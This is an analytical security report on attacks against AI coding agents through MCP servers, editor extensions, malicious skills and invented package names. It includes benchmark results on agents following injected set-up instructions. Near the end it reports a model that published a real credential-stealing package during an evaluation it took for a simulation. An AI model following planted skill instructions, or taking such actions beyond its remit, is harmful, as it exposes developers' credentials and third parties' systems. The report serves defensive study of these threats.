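On build servers, nobody is present to answer a trust prompt, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code skips trust verification in non-interactive runs. Adversa used Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code as an automated job, on a test repository with a malicious MCP server. The MCP server started without approval and sent out the machine's environment variables, including a fake secret the researchers had planted.

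### From the workstation to company systems

When the release-notes server posts to the issue tracker, the tracker checks that the credential is valid. It usually can't determine whether the request came from the developer, the agent or an add-on. A company can limit what each credential can be used to access, but within those limits the service treats an add-on's request as the developer's own.

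One person's credential may also give access to other people's data. Donenfeld and Vanunu tested what an attacker could do with an Anthropic API key stolen through the redirected traffic. Keys in the same workspace share file storage, so they could read, add and delete files there, including files that colleagues had uploaded. The service blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, but they found a way to obtain copies. A developer who opened a malicious repository could therefore have exposed a whole team's files.

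The agent program checks some outgoing data. Auto mode's classifier now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because sending the same code can be routine for one place and a leak for another. This check covers the agent's own uploads but not those an add-on makes from a separate process.

### Whether "working as designed" is an answer

Researchers and vendors largely agree about what the software does, but not about whether it is a flaw or who should fix it.

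OX Security makes the broadest claim, that the weakness is "an architectural design decision baked into Anthropic's official MCP SDKs" rather than an ordinary coding error. To start a local MCP server, the SDKs run the command in the server's settings entry, so an attacker who can write to that entry can run commands on the machine. OX asked Anthropic to restrict which commands the SDKs would run. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers who build on MCP are responsible for checking the input. bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that LangChain and Microsoft gave similar answers. The vendors mainly argue that a general standard should be flexible and not dictate what developers can run.

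The vendors are right that a program can't start a local server without running something, and that a library can't detect whether the developer or an attacker wrote the entry. The product that accepts the entry is better placed to check. OX's own results give this some support, since OX lists five coding tools as vulnerable but the attack worked without any user action only in the editor Windsurf. But OX's work also led to ten CVE entries, many for products that let outsiders supply the command. If so many developers make the same mistake, a safer default in the shared library would help, even if some had to switch it off. OX's estimate of 200,000 vulnerable servers is an upper limit, and the company sells protection against the problem.

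When Adversa reported its findings, Anthropic replied that accepting the folder trust dialog means consenting to the project's whole configuration. CVE-2025-59536 counted as a vulnerability because commands ran before the user consented, whereas the servers in Adversa's report started afterwards. Anthropic closed the Hookify report on the same grounds. Adversa accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the dialog doesn't mention.

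*GhostApproval*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, tests that argument on a different prompt. Wiz found that six coding assistants could follow a link disguised as an ordinary project file to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. Claude Code's approval prompt showed only the harmless name, although the model had identified the real target. Anthropic replied, "This falls outside our current threat model", because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. AWS, Google and Cursor treated the same problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, so the two accounts are not fully consistent.

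The researchers have the better case here. A user who approves a change to one file has not agreed to a change to another, and the program had the information to show the difference. It is more reasonable to hold users responsible for trusting a folder when the dialog names the programs that will start, as Gemini CLI's did.

The vendors also defend asking users only once whether they trust a folder. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI did not prompt again when a trusted folder's settings changed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed Mindgard's reports as intended behaviour. Anthropic expected teams to catch bad changes in code review, and OpenAI worried that more prompts would add to approval fatigue. Mindgard answers that these settings rarely change, so new prompts would be rare too, and that VS Code and Cursor already prompt again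 when an MCP server's configuration changes.

Anthropic's data on prompts partly support both sides. People who face dozens of command prompts stop reading them, as OpenAI feared. But users reject plans far more often than commands, which suggests that they pay more attention to questions that come less often and tell them more about what will happen.

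## Programs that run on installation

MCP servers, editor extensions and packages are programs, so their code can start before the model requests any action for the user to approve. The user's last chance to stop them comes at a different point for each kind.

| Add-on | When the author's code first runs | What the user does just before | What the user could check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package with an install script | During installation | Installs the package, or lets the agent install it | The package's files |
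| Local MCP server | When the harness starts the server | Opens a session with the server in its settings | The start command and the program it names |
| Editor extension | When the editor loads the extension | Installs the extension, or nothing if the editor updates it | The publisher and the version |

### Install scripts

Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's type of computer. With a package from npm, the process goes like this:

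1. The developer or the agent enters an install command. An MCP settings entry can also name a launcher such as npx, which downloads a package and runs it in one step.
2. The package manager downloads the package and everything it depends on.
3. If one of these packages lists an install script, and the package manager's settings allow such scripts, the package manager runs it under the developer's account.
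4. The package manager reports that it has finished.

To catch a malicious script, a developer has to read the package's files before step 3. Deleting the package after step 4 doesn't undo anything the script has done, such as installing a second program. In February 2026, a tampered release of the coding agent Cline installed OpenClaw on developers' machines this way.

Turning off install scripts blocks only attacks that run during installation. In late September 2025, Koi found two backdoors in mcp-runcommand-server, an npm package that lets an agent run commands on the developer's machine. One opened during installation, so it affected even people who installed the package only to look at it. The other opened each time the server started, so it also worked on machines that blocked install scripts. Each let the attacker run commands with the developer's access.

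The server worked as advertised, so a developer who tested it would have seen correct results. Its first version, published on September 6, was clean. Koi counted hundreds of installs in the weeks before the malicious update of September 30, but that figure doesn't measure how many people received the update.

### How a local MCP server gets the developer's access

A package's install script runs once, whereas a local MCP server starts again with each session that uses it:

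1. The harness reads the server's settings entry.
2. The harness runs the command in that entry as a *child process*, a program that another program launches.
3. The operating system runs the child under the same user account, so it can generally open the same files as the developer. By default the child also receives a copy of the harness's environment variables, although a harness can pass on a shorter list.
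4. The server sends the harness a list of its tools for the model's prompt.
5. When the model calls a tool, the server does the work in its own process and returns a result.

The server has ambient authority from step 3 onwards. Withholding the environment variables helps somewhat, but the server can still open the .env file or shell profile where the developer set them. A server at a web address, by contrast, runs on somebody else's computer and receives only what the agent sends it.

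At step 1, the developer can notice something wrong by reading the server's entry or, for a project's server, the approval prompt. The entry often contains little more than a package name, so a useful check also requires reading the package. The server's code is already running by the time its tools appear in the agent's list at step 4. At step 5, a permission prompt can show which tool the model is about to call and what input it will send, but not which files the server then opens.

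### Kaspersky's test of a malicious server

To test how much a developer would notice, the security company Kaspersky had its incident-response team build a malicious MCP server, according to its research site, Securelist. The team packaged the server for PyPI and gave it three tools, for analysing a project's structure, checking its configuration files and tuning the development environment. Acting as an unsuspecting user on a lab machine set up like a developer's workstation, they installed the package, started the server by hand and connected Cursor to it. Cursor did not launch the server as a child process in this set-up, but the server still ran under the user's account and could reach the same files.

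All three tools worked. Each also triggered a hidden search of the project folder and of system folders where credentials usually sit. The search looked for:

- .env files, SSH keys and cloud credentials
- API tokens, certificates and database connection strings
- saved browser passwords and payment card data
- cryptocurrency wallets

For each matching file, the server sent up to the first 100 kilobytes to an address the researchers controlled. It removed the secrets from what it returned to Cursor, so the user saw only the advertised project analysis and suggestions.

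The first sign of trouble came from outside the editor, when a network sensor flagged a request to an address that resembled one of GitHub's. The team then recorded the machine's traffic, decoded a request and found that it contained the test project's API key and a database address with its password. A monitoring tool showed the server's process searching through large numbers of files. A developer without a network sensor would probably have kept using the tools.

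Kaspersky sells security software and designed this server to succeed, so the test shows what the access allows but doesn't measure how common such servers are. The decoded request contained only the project's variables. The server also targeted browser passwords and wallets, but stealing them can take more than copying a file, because browsers usually encrypt saved passwords. The server would have failed a code review, since its source contained a readable list of the secrets it sought.

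### A copied email server

A real attacker used a simpler method. Postmark, an email delivery company, publishes an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send email through its service. On September 15, 2025, someone unconnected to Postmark uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, version 1.0.16 followed two days later with one added line of code that blind-copied every email the server sent to the attacker's address. The emails arrived as usual, and recipients couldn't see the extra address.

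The agent gave the server each message to send, so the server didn't have to search the machine. Such messages can include password resets, invoices and internal memos. A sandbox around the server's files would not have protected them. A rule limiting the server to Postmark's own service would also have failed, because the copies went out through the same service as the originals. Apart from the code, the theft would have been visible in the log of sent mail, where the extra recipient would appear.

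Anyone who compared the package with Postmark's version on GitHub would have found the added line. Postmark said it had no involvement with the npm package, so only the name connected the package to the company.

npm recorded 1,643 downloads before the author deleted the package. This total covers all versions, including the clean ones, and automated systems also download packages, so the number of victims is probably lower. Koi, which discovered the package, described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Its chief technology officer spoke of "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails", but nobody has published a count.

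A high download count can also mislead. Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, describes a fake editor extension for Solidity, a language for writing blockchain programs. The Open VSX registry showed more than 50,000 downloads before the extension's removal in July 2025. The only known victim, a developer who used Cursor, lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

### The altered Claude Code extension

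An editor extension starts inside a program that the developer already has open:

1. The editor downloads the extension from its marketplace and unpacks it.
2. When the editor starts, or when the developer opens something that needs the extension, the editor loads the extension's main file.
3. Loading the file runs any code that its author has placed outside a function.
4. The editor calls the extension's activation function, which normally begins the extension's work.

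*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026), written for the security firm Phorion, explains that the extension has the permissions of the editor and of the user running it. New users decide whether to install the extension, but existing users may receive a new version without making a decision, because editors update extensions in the background.

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace distributed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under the extension's genuine identifier. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, this lasted from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, about 11 hours. The notice first named version 2.1.313. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Cursor later added version 2.1.312 and specified the Windows and macOS builds.

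The attacker had inserted code at the start of the main file, so the code ran at step 3, before the extension's activation function and before the developer had to start a conversation with Claude. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the package had no install scripts, so a rule blocking them would have made no difference. The inserted code suppressed nearly all its errors, and the real extension kept working.

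The code attempted five things:

1. It sent the attacker details of the machine, including the user name, the Git email address and the names of environment variables. It left out the variables' values, but the names can reveal which services a developer uses.
2. It added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys that can log in to the developer's account.
3. It tried to turn on the computer's SSH service, which accepts remote logins.
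4. It opened a connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back to the machine.
5. It installed background scripts to restore that connection after a restart or an interruption.

The third step, turning on the SSH service, mostly failed. It requires administrator rights, which an extension normally doesn't have, and the code also contained mistakes. On a Mac, the code first checked whether remote login was off. Without administrator rights, this check returned an error. The code treated the error as if remote login were already on and skipped the step. On Windows, according to Hall, the code passed the set-up command to a Unix shell that a standard installation doesn't have.

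Hall points out that even where this step failed, the backdoor would work on a Mac if the user had already turned remote login on, or did so later. Cursor's conclusion that the attacker could not have logged in to these machines is therefore too broad. The risk lasted until the hosting company took the attacker's server offline at Cursor's request. Cursor has not published how many affected machines had remote login on, or whether the attacker logged in to any of them.

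The figure of 5,000 users is also an upper limit, because it covers everyone who requested the affected versions from the marketplace's cache that day, and some of them may never have run the code. Uninstalling the extension leaves the SSH key and the background scripts in place, so Cursor published tools for removing both. It also told users to use a different computer to replace any credentials that the affected machine could reach.

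### How the copy reached the marketplace

Early reports disagreed about where the altered copy came from. OpenSourceMalware said it had obtained its sample from Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, and suggested that someone might have compromised an Anthropic employee's account. Socket checked the early claims against registry records and concluded in *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), published the same day, that the malicious extension was in Cursor's marketplace.

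Anthropic denied that anyone had breached its systems. One of its engineers said that an attacker "used access to Cursor's marketplace to publish a tampered copy" (Heaton, 2026, *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*). Microsoft confirmed that the altered versions had never been on its own extension marketplace or on npm.

Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* supported Anthropic's account and traced the attack back to one of Cursor's suppliers:

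1. An attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for other businesses.
2. The key opened a store of records from users' coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was permitted to use for training models.
3. A few of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into online tools that Cursor used internally.
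4. Data from Cursor's internal systems contained another credential, which gave the attacker access to the marketplace's cache, where it keeps copies of extensions ready for download.
5. The attacker placed the altered extension directly in the cache. Open VSX never had it.

Secrets left in saved agent conversations can therefore endanger people far from the machine where the conversation took place. The attack also enlarges *P*, the set of parties who can supply code to a developer's session. *P* included Anthropic, as the extension's publisher, and anyone who could write to Cursor's cache, so no improvement to Anthropic's release process would have prevented the attack.

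In its update, Cursor doesn't name the attacker or specify which of Fireworks' two October breaches exposed the key. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first on October 6 and attributed it to a well-known criminal group seeking money. In the second, attackers reached its development machines on October 24 through a cloud provider.

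Cursor hasn't identified the credential the attacker used to access the cache or explained why it still worked on October 29. The update describes Cursor detecting the intrusion and starting to replace credentials before it describes the malicious extension, but it doesn't date those first two steps. If the update is in chronological order, the attacker used a credential that Cursor had not yet replaced.

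Cursor also hasn't explained why the marketplace served a file that didn't match the one on Open VSX. Comparing the two files' hashes, short codes calculated from their contents, would have exposed the difference. Cursor verified every other extension in the marketplace after the attack, so some check of this kind was possible.

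## Skills as instructions the agent carries out

A skill's text works only through the model, unlike an MCP server or an editor extension. An attacker who writes a malicious skill therefore usually needs the agent to follow its instructions, and sometimes needs the user to cooperate too.

### How an agent loads a skill

Agents read a skill in stages, an arrangement that *PhantomSkill* (2026) calls progressive disclosure. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, describe the first three steps:

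1. The harness adds each skill's name, location and short description to the prompt.
2. The model decides whether any of the skills applies to the user's request.
3. If one does, the agent opens its SKILL.md file, and the full instructions enter the prompt.
4. If the instructions refer to scripts or other files, the agent reads or runs them as it needs them.

Harmful text in a skill's short description enters the model's context in every session. Harmful text in the full instructions takes effect only after the model selects the skill, which gives an attacker a reason to write a description that fits many tasks. Harmful code in a script may never enter the model's context, because an agent can run a script without opening it first.

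An agent usually runs a skill's commands after the model has received the skill's text, but Claude Code can run some commands before then, as Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) points out.

### Why prose is enough

Unlike many attacks on ordinary software, a malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a flaw, such as a program's mishandling of a malformed file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes this to the lack of isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority. The agent is working as its makers intended when it follows the skill's instructions with the developer's access.

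Schmotz and colleagues built an example from a skill for making presentations. Its design advice includes an instruction to back up each finished document to a central server, which belongs to the attacker. The skill contains no malicious script, and the instruction looks like one a company might really give.

The same line would be legitimate in a company that does have such a server, so without a policy the agent has to guess whether to follow it. The researchers therefore wrote two policies for each ambiguous instruction, one that permits the action and one that forbids it. A good agent should comply under the first and refuse under the second.

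Schmotz and colleagues explain that training a model to ignore all instructions in outside text doesn't help with skills, because skills are themselves instructions and a defence has to find the bad ones among the good.

### Three routes to harm

*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 3,944 malicious skills for testing scanners, sorts them by whether the attack is in the code, in the instructions or in both. Either the agent or the user can carry out the malicious instructions.

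| Route | Who carries out the harmful step | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden script | The computer, once something starts the script | A review of the file beforehand, or a sandbox |
| Instruction to the agent | The agent, with its own tools | A refusal by the model, or a permission rule or prompt |
| Instruction passed on to the user | The user, by installing a program or typing a password | The user's suspicion, or a warning from the operating system |

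### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHavoc, the best-known attack through skills, used both kinds of instruction. In early February 2026, Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the company, ran the audit with an OpenClaw bot and validated every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which they named ClawHavoc.

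The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section. This section listed another program as required and explained how to get it, but the program was malware. The instructions had Windows users download and run a file, and Mac users copy a command from a web page into the Terminal.

The attackers offered the same trick under many names. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube, 51 for finance and social media, 34 for betting on prediction markets and 28 that promised automatic updates. Another 29 had names that resembled the name of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. With three smaller groups, Koi's categories add up to 345, so the individual counts are approximate.

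Most of these disguises would appeal to cryptocurrency traders and general users of OpenClaw more than to programmers. The six malicious skills outside the campaign were similar in theme but more varied in method:

- Three directed users to install a fake authentication tool.
- Two searched a prediction market as advertised, but a line hidden in the working code gave the attacker control of the machine during a normal search.
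- One posed as a weather tool and sent the bot's settings file, where OpenClaw keeps credentials, to an outside address.

Of the 341 malicious skills, 338 relied on someone following an instruction to install something. The other three contained the malicious code themselves.

By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. This was more than double its earlier count, though the share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Some of the newer skills were disguised as coding agents or security scanners. *SkillGate* (2026) cites a count of 1,184 malicious packages, "roughly 20%" of the skills listed. That is only about 11% of the 10,700 skills in Koi's update, so the percentage must come from a smaller total. Trend Micro, another security company, found over 2,200 malicious skills on GitHub.

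All these figures count listings and don't show how many people installed the skills. One attacker can publish hundreds of nearly identical skills. Koi also used its audit to introduce a free skill scanner and advertise its commercial product.

### What the malware stole

Koi and Trend Micro both identified the Mac program as Atomic macOS Stealer, malware that criminals rent through Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Trend Micro examined 39 skills that largely overlapped with Koi's list. The samples it analysed collected:

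- the user's login password and the contents of the Apple keychain
- saved passwords, cookies and payment cards from 19 browsers
- cryptocurrency wallets
- Telegram and Discord messages
- documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders

Koi also lists SSH keys and shell history among the data the malware steals. Trend Micro's samples didn't steal .env files, which often hold a developer's API keys, and the company couldn't determine why.

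Trend Micro also traced what OpenClaw did with the skill:

1. The agent read that a command-line tool was missing and opened the web page named in the skill.
2. Depending on the model, it then stopped, installed the tool or asked the user to install it.
3. The Mac's built-in security check rejected the program.
4. If the user went ahead anyway, a fake dialog asked for the Mac's password.
5. A last prompt requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Many OpenClaw users may have granted this already.

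Trend Micro describes the agent as a "trusted intermediary". A user who would distrust a strange website may be less careful when their own assistant reports that a tool is missing. But the later steps of the attack still gave an attentive user a chance to stop it, whereas a script hidden in a working skill would not.

### TrojanPony

The campaign that AIR Security named TrojanPony used bundled programs. It had been running since July when AIR reported it on November 26, 2026. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the attacker published "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins on GitHub, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies worked like the originals, which AIR considers safe.

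Each copy contained a Windows program that installed MopsStealer, a trojan that survives restarts and can download further components, including one that steals credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the fake ponytail skill started the program during installation, and the fake agents-council skill started it each time the agent used the skill's main function.

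AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware on November 26. Not all of them contained skills, as the breakdown in IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, makes clear:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks (copies made under other GitHub accounts) of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Copies of a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
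| Hijacked repositories of a real developer | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

The attacker's original account is gone, but the forks remain online. The number of forks doesn't reliably show how many victims there were, because people and bots can fork a repository without installing anything. Star counts were also unreliable. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspect that someone inflated the numbers. One of the fake skills had passed three security scanners and was still on Skills.sh on November 29.

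A developer could have noticed the attack by looking at the files, since a skill rarely has a good reason to contain an .exe or .dll file. AIR recommends that anyone who installed one of the copies reinstall Windows and replace every credential from a clean device. ThreatRoundup adds that users should check their GitHub security log for changes they didn't make. The attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to alter the 20 hijacked repositories and add an automated job that sent out their build secrets.

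### How often agents agreed to harmful set-up steps

ClawHavoc and TrojanPony show that attackers use skills, but not how often an agent goes along with a malicious one. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, measured this for two agents that engineers at Transurban, a toll-road company, can use at work. The experiment went as follows:

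1. The researchers took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a library of known attack techniques for testing defences.
2. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files.
3. Each file presented its command as a set-up step that had to run before any coding.
4. The researchers put one file at a time in a test project and asked the agent to review the available skills and build a simple web app.
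5. The agent had 120 seconds and could take any action without approval.

An attack counted as successful if the transcript showed that the agent had run the command or said it would. Three small language models judged each transcript by majority vote, and one researcher checked 240 by hand. The team then corrected the results for clear statements of intent that the vote had missed.

| | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
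|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, by majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Successful attacks, after the correction | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Successful attacks with commands for sending data out, after the correction | 95.5% | 38.5% |

Which model wrote the description made little difference. Qwen Code accepted commands that send data out much less often than those that looked like local administration, whereas Gemini CLI accepted nearly everything.

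These percentages mostly measure what the agents declared. Only one of the 5,629 completed runs contained confirmation that the harmful command had executed. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the restrictive sandbox. That explanation isn't entirely convincing, because they also report that 120 seconds was enough in preliminary runs for both agents to start the command or decline it. The result for Qwen Code is also less certain than the narrow range suggests. Each judge alone would have given a different figure (22%, 72% and 95%), though the manual check supports about 71%.

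Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound, since a real attacker could use a more elaborate disguise than a single set-up step. However, other parts of the design made the attack easier. The agent was asked to carry out the necessary steps without pausing, and no person or permission rule could stop it. The agent also found the skill file in the project, so it never had to pick the skill from a list of descriptions.

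The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 112 runs, or 1.99%. Most of the other unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent either never mentioned the set-up step or mentioned it and went on with the web app. In 74 runs, Qwen Code skipped the step because it seemed irrelevant to the task.

### Whether better models refuse

There is some good evidence that stronger models will recognise malicious instructions and refuse them. When Trend Micro tried a ClawHavoc skill with Claude Opus 4.5, the model recognised the trick and stopped the installation. With the older GPT-4o, OpenClaw either installed the fake tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Pillar Security reports that in a real attack on popular GitHub repositories, Claude Code detected an injected instruction and refused it within 82 seconds.

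*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using 263 risky skills from two marketplaces and pairing each with a harmless task in a sandbox. Of these, 139 were malicious, and the other 124 were dangerous only if the agent went beyond what the user had asked. The sandbox replaced outside services with imitations and recorded what the agent tried to do. An AI evaluator then judged whether the agent had acted unsafely and whether it had warned the user.

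| Model | Agent program | Acted unsafely | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 17.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 20.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 19.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Codex | 39.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 26.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 43.7% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini CLI | 52.9% | 19.8% |

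Gemini 3 Flash acted unsafely in less than half of the *OpenSkillRisk* tests, compared with about 96% in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different skills and different definitions of success, so neither figure is the model's general rate of failure. The *OpenSkillRisk* rates may also be higher than they would be for marketplace skills in general, because the researchers revised tasks until a trial agent reached the risky decision.

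Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the larger GPT model did much better than the smaller one. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in Claude Code, acted unsafely slightly more often than the older DeepSeek V3.2, at 32.3% against 30.0%. All three American companies have released newer models since these tests, and those may do better.

Some agents recognised the danger and acted anyway, or warned the user only after the harm was done. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided unsafe actions almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but warned the user far less often. If the agent avoids the danger without mentioning it, the skill stays installed, and the user may run it later with a weaker model.

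### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate measures how models respond to instructions they can assess. A model can sometimes assess a script too. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, Qwen Code read a set-up script, found suspicious code and declined to run it. A compiled program such as the one in TrojanPony is much harder to assess because the agent can't read it as ordinary text. Where the harness runs a skill's commands first, the model has no chance to refuse them. A model that refused every suspicious request to install something might have stopped up to 338 of the 341 skills in Koi's audit, but it would have had much less evidence for refusing the other three or the TrojanPony copies.

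Instructions that look like ordinary set-up are also difficult to guard against because an agent may follow them to fix an error. Falcon Internet describes an attack that used a project's README instead of a skill. A package installed normally and then failed with a believable error. To fix it, the agent ran the initialisation command from the README, which fetched malware that had never been in the repository. Researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN commented that Claude Code "decided to fix an error" and never decided to open a shell for the attacker.

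A model could avoid this by refusing all set-up steps, but it would then be of little use, since legitimate software often needs them too. *Skill-Inject* therefore treats compliance as correct when a policy permits the action. The models of February 2026 still carried out up to 80% of the attacks in that benchmark.

An attacker can also try more than once. Schmotz and colleagues tried each of the benchmark's most obviously harmful instructions five times, varying the skill, the task and the position of the instruction. With most models, more than half of these instructions succeeded at least once. An average refusal rate per attempt therefore overstates a model's safety against an attacker who can publish many versions of a skill, as the ClawHavoc attackers did.

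A model's refusal to carry out a skill's instructions does not protect a user who follows them by hand. The ClawHavoc prerequisites were in the skills' documentation, where anyone could read them and paste the command into the Terminal.

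## When the agent chooses what to install

The developer chose most of the add-ons described so far, even where the agent carried out the harmful step. But agents also pick packages, and sometimes MCP servers, on their own during a task. The model chooses based on its training and the text in its prompt, so an attacker who can get the right text into the prompt, or the right package into a registry, may not need to deceive a person.

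### From a request to an installation

Chen, a researcher at the Chinese technology company Tencent, described in February 2026 what happens when a developer asks an agent to build a website with Django, a Python toolkit:

1. The agent works out what the request involves.
2. The model decides which other packages the site needs, and which version of each.
3. The agent writes these into the project's list of dependencies and runs the install command.

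A developer who names one package may end up with many. Chen argues that people can check an unfamiliar package on its website or in its repository, while agents typically install it straight away. Chen may overestimate how carefully people check. Attackers have long practised *typosquatting*, registering a name one or two letters away from a popular one, which works because people mistype names and don't notice. Agents can repeat such mistakes. In one of Chen's demonstrations, a misspelt name in the user's request led the agent to try to install a poisoned package.

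If the developer must still approve an install command, the approval prompt shows little more than the package's name. When the command runs without approval, it is possible that nobody looks at the name.

*P* stands for the parties who can supply code or instructions to a session. When the agent chooses what to install, *P* includes the owner of any package it might pick and anyone who can write text that it reads before choosing.

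### Invented package names

Language models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. The install command usually fails harmlessly, but anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore collect the names that models tend to invent and publish malware under them. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term *slopsquatting* for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

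The standard measurement of how often models name nonexistent packages is a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, which covered 576,000 code samples from 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of these names each appeared in only one model's output.

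In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the study with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model received the original study's 39,969 programming prompts. In November 2026, Churilov checked the suspect names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and repeating the check after at least 12 hours. A name counted as invented if no package had that name when the model wrote it.

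| Model | Invented share of Python packages named | Invented share of JavaScript packages named | Both languages | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

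GPT-5.4-mini looks good in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

These rates are about the same as those of 2024's commercial models, the best of which scored 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, no longer does much worse than the commercial ones. But Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning and both Claude models without extended thinking. Stronger models, or the same ones with more reasoning, might do better.

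An invented name is dangerous only if somebody has registered it. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months. If models produced every invented name equally often, 4 or 5 of every 10,000 packages they named would be invented names that someone had since registered (about 4.5% × 1%), and not everyone who registers one is an attacker. Churilov found one name that someone had registered with malware after the models produced it. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed.

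An attacker would choose names deliberately, though. The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. The registries' rules block some of these names. Churilov estimates that searching for such names on the scale of the study costs about $1,160.

So far attackers don't seem to be rushing to register invented names. Churilov's list of them was accidentally public for six months, and people registered the published names no faster than the unpublished ones, though the margin of error allows for an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points.

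### Whether agents catch the mistake

Churilov measured single answers from models, but a coding agent can see that an installation has failed, search the registry and try another name. No one seems to have measured a comparable rate for agents that search before they install. They probably end up with fewer invented names, because a search can lead them to the intended package.

A search is much less useful once an attacker has registered the name, because both the installation and a check that the package exists will succeed. The agent would need to check something else, such as the package's age or whether a known project links to it. The registry's description of the package isn't reliable evidence because the attacker wrote it, and reading it also puts the attacker's text into the agent's prompt.

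Chen's experiments come closer to real use. Chen tested one widely used but unnamed model and found that it invented package names in up to 40% of cases when the request was complex and unusual, such as a request for components to improve a website's visual effects. The 40% is a maximum from selected scenarios, so it doesn't conflict with Churilov's much lower averages.

Chen then registered a package name that the model often invented, along with the version numbers it tended to give. The package contained no executable code. Over 20 days it received more than 500 downloads, excluding those by servers that copy the whole registry. That was nearly a thousandth as many as the genuine package received and far more than unused packages normally get. Chen treats this as evidence that agents install invented names in real projects. It probably is, but download counts don't show who or what downloaded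 the package.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure about a security evaluation whose isolation had failed. During the evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 found set-up instructions naming a Python package that didn't exist. The model, whose reasoning treated the exercise as a simulation, wrote a credential-stealing package under that name and published it on the real PyPI. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a security company's scanner, so even downloads that lead to the code being run don't always come from developers or coding agents.

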